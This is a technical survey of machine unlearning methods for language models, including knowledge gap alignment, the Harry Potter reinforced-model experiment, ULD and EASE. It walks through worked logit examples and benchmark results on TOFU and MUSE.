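Mirlach and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, ReGUn runs the teacher only on held-out pictures, but the frozen and retrained models differ most on the forget set, by 1.3 to 4 times as much as on held-out pictures. Second, ReGUn averages the teacher's outputs, which removes most of the remaining difference. Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, about 2.7% of it remains in q on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 11% on Tiny ImageNet. Replacing the teacher changes q less than half as much as drawing a different held-out batch does.

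Averaging would have this effect whenever q mostly reflects how many pictures of each class are in the batch, since any competent teacher gets that roughly right. The experiment on the size of the held-out set also suggests this. When the forget set was half of Tiny ImageNet, the average gap was 1.37 with 90 held-out pictures and 1.42 with all 9,000, although 90 pictures are too few to cover the 200 classes. The gap grew to 2.94 with about 28 pictures and 6.37 with nine.

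The retrained teacher helped when the forget set was an entire class. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the average gap from 1.73 to 0.79, and accuracy on the removed class fell from 3.4% to 0%, the same as after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, where the forget set was 20 related classes, the gap fell only from 4.72 to 4.42. The held-out set still contained pictures of the removed classes, and the frozen model recognised them, so q kept some probability on those classes. Averaging could not remove this error because it was the same in every batch. When the forget set was only half of a class, the two teachers again performed about equally well.

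### When the outside data doesn't match

Both methods assume that the outside data comes from the same distribution as the forget set. In the two-class KGA example above, suppose the new data is harder, so that A_D gives the correct class only 0.50. The gap is then 0.83, and training lowers the forgotten example's probability to 0.50 as well, which is over-forgetting if a retrained model would give it 0.80. If the new data is so easy that A_D gives the correct class 0.93, the gap is 0.004. The forgotten example started with the same gap, so the forgetting loss is already zero and the model forgets nothing.

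Overlap between the new data and the forget set has the same effect as data that is too easy. If the forget set contains a news article and the new data contains a lightly edited reprint, the original model will predict the reprint well because it memorised the article. The reference then includes the influence that the developer wants to remove. ReGUn has a milder version of this problem with whole classes, because the frozen model's predictions on the held-out pictures depended on what it had learned from the forget set.

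Even a well-matched set represents only typical unseen data. If a particular deleted fact also appears in a retained document, a retrained model would still learn it, but the set can't show this. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) instead estimates the retrained model's outputs using data attribution, which predicts how changing the training set would alter a model's outputs. It then fine-tunes the original model to match those estimates. This method doesn't need similar outside data, but it does need accurate attribution.

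### Unseen text for a model trained on the web

An image researcher can get unseen data by setting aside a tenth of CIFAR-10 before training. For a language model trained on much of the public web, the obvious source is text written after the training data was collected. Researchers who study membership inference also need comparable seen and unseen examples, and they have relied on such text for years, with discouraging results.

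According to *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), later text shares fewer seven-word sequences with the training corpus than a held-out sample of that corpus does. *SoK* (2024), a review of this research, reports that a classifier given only the words a text contains can separate the "seen" and "unseen" halves of the published datasets built this way, without querying the language model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applied a membership attack to two sets of Wikipedia articles that the model had never trained on, one from the same period as the training data and one from after 2023. The attack still told them apart, so it was detecting the date of the text rather than whether the model had trained on it.

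A model's behaviour on recent text is therefore a biased estimate of its behaviour on older text it never saw. If the newer text is less predictable, as the lower overlap suggests, KGA will over-forget. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* recommends checking candidate text against a sample left out of the training corpus, but a developer who has such a sample could use it directly as the reference.

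Mirlach and colleagues suggest reserving data when it is first collected, or obtaining it later from verified non-members. On the web, reserving a document is not enough, because copies and quotations of it may remain in the training data. A random reserve also helps little with a narrow forget set. If a developer must remove everything a deceased novelist published, there may be no unseen text by that author for comparison. KGA would then have to use other novelists' books, which may be easier or harder for the model to predict.

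## A model trained to know more: the Harry Potter experiment

A developer who has to remove seven famous novels from a language model can't easily find comparable text that the model wasn't trained on. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, mention knowledge gap alignment but doubt that its assumptions hold for this task. Because a model that was never trained on the books is hard to produce, they instead trained a model further on them, which is easy. Comparing that model with the original helps identify which predictions come from the books.

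The experiment predates TOFU and MUSE, and Eldan and Russinovich believed their method was the first effective unlearning technique for generative language models. They applied it to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Meta's pretraining of the model took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while the final unlearning step took about one GPU-hour.

They wanted to know what a model that had never read the books would predict for each token in them, which they call the *generic prediction*. Gradient ascent doesn't supply one. Given the text "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

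### The reinforced model

The *reinforced model* is the original model after three more epochs of training on the forget set. This set contains the books (2.1 million tokens) and about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them. The reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when the prompt doesn't mention the books.

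If a token's logit rises during the extra training, the books are the likely reason. Eldan and Russinovich therefore lower such tokens in proportion to the rise:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a model's list of logits. The baseline is the original model, α is the forgetting strength, which they set to 5, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the book's next word is "Ron" and the two models give these logits:

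| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Rise, after ReLU | Generic logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 11 | 1 | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 |
| her | 8 | 7.5 | 0 | 8 − 5 × 0 = 8 |

"Her" now has the highest score, so it replaces "Ron" as the training label. Any α above 2 would have changed the label. These logits are invented, but the same replacement occurs in Eldan and Russinovich's training data, in a passage where Hermione is clutching at Ron.

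Without the ReLU, "her" would get a logit of 10.5, which does no harm. But an irrelevant token whose logit fell from 2 to 0 would get 12 and become the label. Eldan and Russinovich explain that they are interested only in the logits that increased, and that the ReLU version seemed to work better.

Adding a constant to every reinforced logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but because of the ReLU it can change the label this formula produces, a side effect they don't discuss. If every reinforced logit in the table were 1 lower, the rise for "Ron" would vanish and "Ron" would remain the label. The formula works only if the extra training leaves the general level of the logits roughly unchanged.

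### Why the contrast is weak

Eldan and Russinovich give two reasons why this contrast doesn't always find the generic prediction. One is that the extra training can reorder answers that all come from the books. Suppose the baseline gives "Ron" a logit of 10 and "Hermione" 9, and the reinforced model, which predicts the plot better, gives them 9.5 and 11. The formula cuts "Hermione" to −1 and leaves "Ron" at 10, so "Ron" becomes more probable than before.

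The extra training also changes little where the original model already predicts the next word with high confidence. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama 2 gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione". If the logit for "Ron" rises only from 15 to 15.1, the correction is 0.5, which is too small for an ordinary name to overtake "Ron". The contrast therefore works least well on prompts that name the main characters, which are also the prompts users are most likely to type.

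### Replacing 1,500 terms

The other half of the method changes the text instead of the model. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list expressions specific to the books, each with a generic substitute. "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The resulting dictionary has about 1,500 entries.

They then ran the original model on the altered text. The model favours "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" but is less likely to predict it after "Jon studies", so the second prediction can serve as the label for the original sentence. This is meant to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. Simply giving "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon" would not break it, because a user could make the same swap in the prompt and translate the answer back.

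Substitution introduces its own errors. If Harry walks up to someone and says "Hi, my name is Harry", the altered text would train the model to continue with "Jon", although the sentence has already called him Harry. Eldan and Russinovich reduce such inconsistencies by excluding each listed term from the loss after its first appearance in a block. They also lower the logits of substitutes for terms that have already appeared.

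The full procedure combines the two halves:

1. Build the dictionary and divide the forget set into blocks of 512 tokens.
2. Run the original model on each block with the listed terms replaced.
3. Run the reinforced model on the same block in its original wording.
4. Put both sets of logits into the formula and take the highest-scoring token at each position as the label.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the original text with these labels, for roughly 150 gradient steps.

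The two models now read different versions of the text, so the contrast measures more than the effect of the extra training. Suppose the original model reads "Jon's two best friends are" and still gives "Ron" a logit of 9, because the rest of the passage hints at the books, while "Sarah" gets 8. The reinforced model reads the sentence with "Harry Potter" in it and gives "Ron" 15.1. The rise is now 6.1 instead of 0.1, and the generic logit for "Ron" drops to −21.5. "Hermione" would drop for the same reason. The combination can therefore avoid both problems with the plain contrast.

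The labels are single tokens, so this is not distillation in the usual sense. Training on them pushes the model toward complete confidence in one answer, as the random labels did in the seizure experiment, but here the answer is usually plausible.

### Familiarity after 120 steps

Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with two *familiarity* scores. For the first, the model completed 300 prompts based on passages from the books, and GPT-4 graded the completions. Names or details unique to the books counted five times as much as details that only fit their themes, such as a mention of wizards that the prompt didn't call for. The second score is the average probability that the model gives to book-specific next tokens on 30 prompts. The last row below averages their results on seven common benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge.

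| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.605 |

Most of the drop came in the first 20 steps, before the benchmark average had changed. If a completion earns one point for a detail unique to the books and a fifth of a point for a thematic one, a score of 0.007 over 300 prompts is equivalent to about two completions with unique details, or ten with only thematic ones.

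The unlearned model's answers were fluent but often invented. It described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. However, the model retained some knowledge of the books. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts, though it attributed the school to a made-up "Harry Hex" series. It also supplied the word "Mudblood" when given the definition.

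These scores can't show whether the model behaves like one trained without the books, because Eldan and Russinovich had no such version of Llama 2 to compare it with. That version's training data would presumably still have mentioned Harry Potter in reviews, news and Wikipedia, so the right familiarity score is probably above zero. Eldan and Russinovich also ran the method on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, after adding the books to its training data. A version without the books would have been a natural comparison, but they report only that the results were qualitatively similar to those for Llama 2.

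### What the reinforced model contributed

Eldan and Russinovich also tested each half of the method separately. With the reinforced model alone, completion familiarity never dropped "by more than a factor of 0.3" under any settings, which presumably means a fall of at most 30%, from 0.290 to about 0.20. The contrast was completely ineffective on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", as expected, because it is weak where the original model is already certain.

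Term replacement alone, which is the full formula with α = 0, did much better. Eldan and Russinovich searched for settings that matched the full method's familiarity score with the least damage to the benchmarks, and they found a match, at a price:

| Benchmark | Original model | Full method | Term replacement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
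| BoolQ | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The average loss was 1.4 percentage points for the full method and 3.1 for term replacement alone. The reinforced model was therefore not necessary for reaching the low familiarity score. It reduced the loss of general ability by about 1.7 points, and some 40% of that difference came from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the figures have no error bars.

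Even this benefit may not require a model with extra training. The full method compares the original wording with the altered wording, as well as one model with another. Where the names already make the original model certain of its prediction, the reinforced model's logits are nearly the same as the original's. Using the original model for both wordings might give much the same correction there. Eldan and Russinovich report no such test, so their ablation can't separate the effect of the extra training from that of comparing two versions of the text.

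Term replacement also depends on a second model, since GPT-4 wrote the dictionary and knew the books. Eldan and Russinovich say that in preliminary experiments they could still extract entities without such knowledge, and they suggest that counting unusual word sequences could help find other distinctive expressions. They also expect non-fiction to be harder, because it has fewer distinctive names and more ideas that replacing terms would not remove.

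### What the released model still knew

Eldan and Russinovich published their model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) did so with a membership attack. It divided the first four books into about 1,000 passages and picked out 188 to which the original and unlearned models gave similar scores. When the unlearned model continued these passages from their first 200 words, GPT-4 judged that 5.3% of the continuations closely resembled the real story. Unlearning was most likely to have failed on these passages, so the rate for the books as a whole is probably lower.

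Some of the model's answers to questions in the same work suggest that the method left some facts from the books intact but weakened their link to Harry Potter. The model correctly said that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, but placed the bank in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton". It also correctly said that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but attributed it to another invented series.

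Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the released model more systematically. They first repeated the familiarity test and found a score of about 0.09, 77% lower than the original model's. Eldan and Russinovich's figures imply a fall of almost 98%. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4 for grading. Eldan and Russinovich had also found GPT-4 inaccurate at this task and checked the final completions by hand.

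Familiarity also stayed below the original model's when Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, although the original model did poorly in those languages too. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised the score modestly, as did short summaries of the series meant to leave out the answers. Further training on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 10% of the series, brought the score close to that of the untouched Llama 2. This result is hard to interpret because a model can learn names and style from that much text even if it knew nothing before. But the original model still scored higher after the same training, so the unlearning had some lasting effect.

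Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity test favoured the method. A high score requires the model to write words peculiar to Harry Potter, which is exactly what the fine-tuning discourages. They therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions and tested the model in two other ways:

- *Trivia.* On questions with two options, the model only had to reply "A" or "B", and the gap to the original model shrank greatly. On short-answer questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original.
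- *Internal knowledge.* Lynch and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick the correct option. With easy wrong options, the probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original. With harder ones, they did somewhat worse.

Lynch and colleagues had no retrained model either, and a model that had never read the books would get some of these questions right. Their results still show that the low familiarity score greatly overstated the loss of knowledge, because the unlearned model could answer about as many trivia questions as before and the information remained in its activations.

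The method also removed knowledge it should have kept. Lynch and colleagues adapted the familiarity test to five related subjects, with about 50 prompts each. Scores fell in four of them, with clear losses in subjects including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The general benchmarks had shown little of this damage.

### Re-examinations without the reinforced model

Later researchers have often tested only part of the method under its original name. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues kept the reinforced model but left out term replacement and fine-tuning. Their version subtracts the difference between the reinforced and original models' predictions each time the model is used, so its MUSE scores don't measure the omitted half of the method, which produced most of the forgetting.

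Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, instead dropped the reinforced model, citing the ablation, and tried to improve the name changes. To make a model forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, for example, their procedure has the original model complete sentences about "Paul Marston" in his place, with an instruction to use its knowledge of Marston. It then moves the probability of the substitute name back to "Wattenbach", so that the text doesn't change subject halfway. The full version repeats this with 20 names, averages the predictions and distils the average into the student.

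This approach needed no retain set and clearly outperformed their reimplementation of the 2023 method on a new test with 100 real but little-known people. Averaging the predictions over many substitute names also made the model invent fewer facts, because the substitutes' different biographies spread the probability over many answers and make "I don't know" more likely. After training on the averaged predictions, the model said the information was unavailable in more than 90% of its answers about the forgotten people.

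On TOFU's 10% task, both the 20-name version and a one-name version with the other improvements passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, but the reimplemented original did not. The one-name version came closer to the retrained model, whose predictions are more sharply peaked. Giving an honest-sounding refusal and imitating a retrained model are different goals, and the number of names affects which one the unlearned model comes closer to.

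Two papers from 2025 again found that the 2023 method left substantial knowledge in models. In *OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025), the method lowered accuracy on four-option Harry Potter questions only from 37.6% to 33.9%, where guessing would give 25%, and on two-option questions from 62.1% to 56.3%. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 3.3 points. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) applied the method to several models and found that adversarial prompts raised the share of answers with a correct reference to the books from 0 to 8.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 15.5% to 53.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

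Russinovich has since worked on the narrower problem of stopping a model from reciting a text while letting it keep what it knows about the story. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), a separate method despite the similar name, removes the correct next token from the model's ten most likely predictions at regular intervals in the memorised text, rescales the rest and trains the model towards the result. On excerpts from *Harry Potter* and nine other well-known books, the longest sequence of words that the output shared with the original, allowing for gaps, fell to between two and five words. The target again comes from the original model's predictions, but the method needs no reinforced model.

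Researchers still use the books to test unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), for instance, uses Harry Potter trivia questions to study how forgotten answers return, but it removes the answers with gradient ascent.

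## An assistant that memorises what should be forgotten

The reinforced model in the Harry Potter experiment had learned the books more thoroughly than the original model, but it also retained everything else the original had learned, so its logits were useful only in comparison with the original's. Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), which Ji and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, trains an assistant that ideally contains information about the forget set and nothing else. A developer can then subtract the assistant's logits directly from the main model's each time the main model predicts a token.

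### Subtracting the assistant's logits

The unlearned model's logits are

l_unlearned = l_original − α · l_assistant

where α is the forgetting strength, 0.75 in the TOFU experiments. In terms of probabilities, the formula divides the original model's probability for each token by the assistant's probability raised to the power α, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the forget set is a biography of Isaac Newton, the prompt is "Isaac Newton was a famous", and α is 0.8:

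| Next token | Original logit | Assistant logit | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physicist | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| painter | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| sailor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

"Painter" remains 2.7 times as probable as "sailor" because the assistant gives both the same logit. The original model therefore determines which answers replace the forgotten one, and the developer doesn't have to specify them.

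After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant should give every token the same logit. If that logit is 3, the formula subtracts 2.4 from every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The amount of forgetting depends on the assistant's confidence as well as on α. If longer training raised its logit for "physicist" from 3 to 6, the new probability would be 0.04 instead of 0.33, and the formula can't be used to tell which of the two a retrained model would give. In effect, ULD estimates Δ, the forget set's contribution to each log-probability, as α times the assistant's log-probability.

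Subtraction can also promote absurd tokens. If the original model gives "banana" a logit of −2 and the assistant gives it −8, the new logit is 4.4, higher than any other in the table. Ji and colleagues therefore use a filter from earlier work on contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weak model's predictions from a strong model's. The filter drops tokens whose probability under the original model is below a set fraction of the top token's. They set this fraction to 0.01, which would remove "banana".

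### Why the loss stays bounded

The assistant minimises

L_assistant = (average prediction loss on the forget set) + β · (average cross-entropy to a uniform distribution on the retain set)

with β = 6.5. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the cross-entropy in the second term is −(1/V) · Σ log p(i), where p(i) is the assistant's probability for token i. It is smallest when the assistant gives every token the same probability.

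The first term can't fall below zero, which it would reach if the assistant predicted the forget set perfectly. The second can't fall below log V, which is about 10.4 for Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary. Gradient ascent maximises the same forget-set loss that ULD minimises, and that loss has no upper bound.

Reversing the goals by changing both signs in the gradient-difference loss isn't quite enough, because the result, L_f − L_r, is also unbounded, and minimising it means gradient ascent on the retain set. The uniform target bounds the second term. The same target made the incompetent teacher a poor guide, but it does no harm here because nobody reads the assistant's output and subtracting a uniform distribution has no effect.

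A lower bound on the assistant's loss doesn't limit forgetting, because the assistant's predictions can keep growing more confident. In practice, Ji and colleagues found that the combined model's loss on the forget set rose steadily and then levelled off, while gradient ascent with a KL penalty quickly diverged.

The reversal also addresses the other weakness of direct fine-tuning, a retain set that can't represent everything worth keeping. The assistant's main task is well defined because the forget set is small and the developer has all of it. On retained knowledge, the assistant only has to give every possible next token about the same probability. In the Newton experiment, ULD's model still answered correctly about Aristotle and Geoffrey Hinton after ten epochs, by which point the model trained with gradient ascent just repeated "Christmas".

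Its answers about Newton were less convincing. After five epochs, the model wrote that Newton was never born and then called him an English mathematician and physicist. After ten, it described him as a fictional character invented for the conversation. These answers are fluent, but a model retrained without one biography of Newton would still have been trained on many other texts about him.

### Eight layers of the original model

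The subtraction works token by token, so the assistant needs the same vocabulary as the original model, and not every model has a smaller relative that shares it. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by building the assistant from the original model. For Llama 2, they take the first 8 of its 32 layers and attach the original output layer, which turns internal activations into logits.

They freeze all these parameters and train only small adapters, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices, at the rank of 32 used here, have about 262,000 in total. The assistant has fewer than 20 million trainable parameters, and an epoch of training takes less than a third as long as with NPO.

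According to Ji and colleagues, the assistant ignores retained knowledge outside the retain set because it was never trained on any. This assistant's eight layers come from a model that was trained on everything, so that isn't literally true. More likely, the output layer, which normally reads the activations of layer 32, can extract few facts from layer 8.

### Results on TOFU

Besides forget quality and model utility, Ji and colleagues report ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the reference answer. The retrained model's scores are in brackets.

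| Authors removed | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forgotten authors | ROUGE-L, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.62 | 40.7 (37.6) | 98.3 (98.5) |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 41.2 (39.3) | 93.4 (98.1) |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 42.6 (39.8) | 85.9 (98.2) |

All three forget qualities are far above the 0.05 threshold. The answers about forgotten authors are also similar in type to a retrained model's. When asked for books by the invented author Takashi Nakamura, both models made up plausible titles, while several fine-tuned baselines repeated a single word.

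Ji and colleagues claim in their abstract that ULD "loses 0% of model utility", while baselines lose 17% on average for comparable forgetting. The 17% matches the loss for NPO combined with training on retained examples, which averaged a utility of 0.51 over the three tasks. ULD's utility stayed at 0.62, the same as the original model's, but its ROUGE-L for retained authors fell from 98.2 to 85.9 on the 10% task.

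The two results are compatible because utility, a harmonic mean, depends mostly on its lowest scores. Reducing one score from 0.98 to 0.86 lowers a mean of 0.62 by less than 0.01. Utility therefore barely reflects the damage, although it affects the knowledge most similar to what was removed. The damage is still much smaller than with direct fine-tuning, where no method in the comparison scored above 41.1 on the same measure.

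Ji and colleagues scored every method at the epoch with the highest forget quality, which a developer couldn't identify without a retrained model. This rule also favours ULD because it ignores utility. ULD's utility hardly changes during training, so the choice of epoch matters little, but a fine-tuned model may reach its best forget quality after its utility has collapsed. However, a method that works at almost any epoch is easier to use without a retrained model.

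The results hold across repeated runs. Cong and colleagues ran ULD with three random seeds and found average forget qualities of 0.97, 0.69 and 0.55 on the three tasks.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B for one epoch on 400 excerpts from *Harry Potter* and then tried to remove them, with α at 0.5. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks was 66.9% before and after. The ROUGE-L overlap between the model's continuations and the real text fell from 17.0 to 4.6. They count this as effective unlearning because it is below the 9.0 Mistral scored before fine-tuning. By the usual standard it is over-forgetting, since the natural reference is the model before fine-tuning.

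### Paraphrases and wrong answers

ULD also uses another model, GPT-3.5, to prepare the assistant's training data. For each question and answer in the forget set, GPT-3.5 writes two paraphrases and two wrong answers. ULD adds the paraphrases to the forget data so that the assistant learns the facts in more than one wording. It adds the wrong answers to the retain data, where the training target is a uniform distribution, so that the assistant doesn't give a memorised answer to every question of a similar form. On the 10% task, this expands the forget data and the retain data from 400 examples to 1,200 each.

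Without these additions the method fails on TOFU's 10% task:

| Paraphrases | Wrong answers | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forgotten | ROUGE-L, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 × 10^−7 | 0.53 | 13.7 | 34.1 |
| No | Yes | 1 × 10^−9 | 0.63 | 43.8 | 84.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.51 | 0.55 | 12.7 | 72.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 0.62 | 42.4 | 86.4 |

The paraphrases account for nearly all the forget quality. An assistant that has memorised only one wording assigns little probability to others, so subtracting its logits leaves them mostly intact. TOFU's truth ratio would penalise this heavily. The ratio is built from paraphrased and wrong answers, so the added data has the same form as the test text. Leaking a fact in different words is a real failure, but the ablation may overstate how much the paraphrases would help on another benchmark.

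The wrong answers mainly protect the rest of the model. They also prevent over-forgetting, raising the overlap on forgotten authors from 12.7 to 42.4, close to the retrained model's 39.8. One likely reason is that the assistant trains on both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. At the first token of the answer, the forget term rewards the right word and the retain term rewards a uniform distribution over words, which keeps the assistant from becoming too confident.

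To check that ULD's advantage didn't come simply from having more data, Ji and colleagues gave the baselines the same additions. Every baseline in their main comparison got worse. For NPO with a KL penalty, forget quality fell from 0.07 to 0.0001 and utility from 0.32 to 0.08. The extra text therefore doesn't help every method. This is a less fair test of the objectives themselves, because the wrong answers were designed for a model that is supposed to ignore them, while a baseline's retain term trains the model to predict them or to keep its original predictions on them.

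Ji and colleagues acknowledge that creating suitable additions for other kinds of data can be difficult. Private data poses a further problem, since sending the text to an outside model for paraphrasing may itself breach the deletion request.

### When forgotten and retained facts share features

ULD subtracts everything the assistant has learned, and only part of that is specific to the forget set. A biography of Newton consists mostly of ordinary English, and the forget loss rewards the assistant for predicting "of" and "the" as well as "gravity". Suppose the original model gives "of" a logit of 9 and "near" a logit of 6 after "He was born in the town", while the assistant gives them 5 and 0. With α at 0.75, "of" drops to 5.25 and "near" stays at 6, so "near" becomes the more likely word. A retrained model would still prefer "of", because it would have learned the phrase from other text.

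This may be why ULD's answers are less fluent. Cong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the naturalness of 200 answers from 0 to 5. ULD averaged 3.1 and the retrained model 4.6.

Similar facts cause the same kind of error. An assistant trained on Newton's biography might learn that famous scientists are physicists. For "Albert Einstein was a famous", it might then give "physicist" a logit of 2 instead of keeping its logits flat. If the original logits are again 4, 2 and 1 and α is 0.8, the probability of "physicist" falls from 0.84 to 0.52, although nobody asked for Einstein to be forgotten. Lowering α would preserve more knowledge of Einstein but also more of Newton. With a single assistant, the developer can't treat the two differently unless the training data happens to separate them.

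In examples from TOFU, ULD left some information it should have removed and lost some detail it should have kept. After ULD was used to unlearn the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the model answered a reworded question about her with "Hsiao Lin-Ying", which keeps her surname. When asked what the retained author Jaime Vasquez writes, it answered "crime", while the original and retrained models both specified true crime.

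### EASE: a second assistant that adds knowledge back

Cong and colleagues published an extension of ULD in November 2026, in the paper that defines Δ. Their method is called EASE (Evidence Attribution and Subtraction Estimator). It adds a second assistant whose logits restore what the first one should not have removed:

l_EASE = l_original − β⁻ · l_deletion + β⁺ · l_compensation

The two weights were both 0.8 in most of the TOFU experiments with Llama 2. Training works as follows:

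1. Convert every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Score each retained question by its similarity to the closest question in the forget set.
3. Put the highest-scoring retained examples in a *near* set and the rest in a *far* set. On TOFU's 5% task, the near set is 40 examples out of 200.
4. Train the *deletion assistant* to predict the forget set and the near set, and to be uniform on the far set.
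5. Train the *compensation assistant* to predict only the near set, and to be uniform on the forget set and the far set.

Both assistants are shortened copies of the original model with LoRA adapters, as in ULD. With Llama 2 7B, running both alongside the original takes about 1.56 times the compute of running the original alone.

It may seem odd to train the deletion assistant on examples that should be kept. But a single assistant tends to affect similar facts anyway, and training both assistants on the same neighbours makes this side effect easier to cancel:

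| Subject of the prompt | Deletion assistant | Compensation assistant | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Confident | Flat | Lowers the answer |
| Retained and similar | Confident | Confident | Cancels out |
| Retained and unrelated | Flat | Flat | None |

In the Einstein example, a compensation assistant that also gives "physicist" a logit of 2 restores the probability to 0.84. But the assistant may generalise to Newton as well. If it gives "physicist" a logit of 1 on the Newton prompt, it raises the probability there from 0.33 to 0.52 and undoes part of the forgetting.

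Cong and colleagues prove that the best correction with two assistants is never further from Δ than the best correction with the deletion assistant alone. This follows because setting β⁺ to zero removes the second assistant. But the proof assumes the best weights for each prompt, while EASE uses the same two weights for every prompt in a task. The proof therefore shows that a second assistant can help, but doesn't guarantee that it will with EASE's weights.

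### How much the second assistant helps

With three random seeds on Llama 2 7B, the averages on TOFU were:

| Authors removed | Forget quality, ULD | Forget quality, EASE | Utility, ULD | Utility, EASE | Retained ROUGE-L, ULD | Retained ROUGE-L, EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 88.3 | 79.4 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 84.2 | 82.0 |

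EASE's forget quality is clearly higher on the two larger tasks. Surprisingly, although the compensation assistant is meant to protect retained authors, EASE reproduces their answers less accurately than ULD does, by nine points on the 5% task. EASE's utility is higher than ULD's, but it also exceeds the retrained model's, which was between 0.57 and 0.59 in the same study, so the gain doesn't bring EASE closer to retraining.

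Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 questions that each ask about one forgotten and one retained author, using TOFU's 1% task and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. EASE reduced the overlap with the forgotten answers to 0.245, from 0.315 for ULD, which they report as 22.2% less leakage. But the retrained model, which is the target, scored 0.282, so EASE (0.037 below) and ULD (0.033 above) are about equally far from it. On the retained half of the questions, ULD scored 0.249, EASE 0.259 and the retrained model 0.246.

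One of these questions asked which award the forgotten author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had received, and for which book. ULD's model still named the Prix Goncourt and the right book. EASE's model misspelled his name and credited him with an invented "Mediterranean Fiction Prize" for a different book. Both models correctly answered the part about the retained author.

The MUSE results depend on the task. These are also averages over three seeds, apart from the retrained models:

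| Task | Model | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Retrained | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| News | ULD | 4.0 | 41.5 | 34.4 |
| News | EASE | 12.1 | 34.2 | 53.1 |
| Books | Retrained | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Books | ULD | 11.7 | 19.3 | 52.1 |
| Books | EASE | 12.8 | 6.8 | 55.2 |

On News, EASE is closer to retraining on every measure. ULD suppressed the articles' wording far too much but left too much of their content, and the model lost over a third of its utility. EASE also reduced privacy leakage from 75 to 33, though this is still far outside MUSE's acceptable range. On Books, Cong and colleagues treat EASE's low knowledge score as a success. But the retrained model scores much higher, presumably because the retain set includes the fan-written wiki, and ULD's score is closer to it. EASE was designed for this overlap between forgotten and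 retained evidence, but its compensation assistant didn't preserve it.

### Choosing the neighbours

EASE's results can depend heavily on the near set. On the 5% task with Llama 2, Cong and colleagues varied the set's size and kept the other settings fixed. Retained ROUGE-L was 79.2 with 40 examples, but 3.7 with 20 and 3.8 with 80. Choosing the 40 examples from a pool of 500 instead of 200 also reduced the score to about 4, even though the larger pool contained closer neighbours. Random examples gave 4.1.

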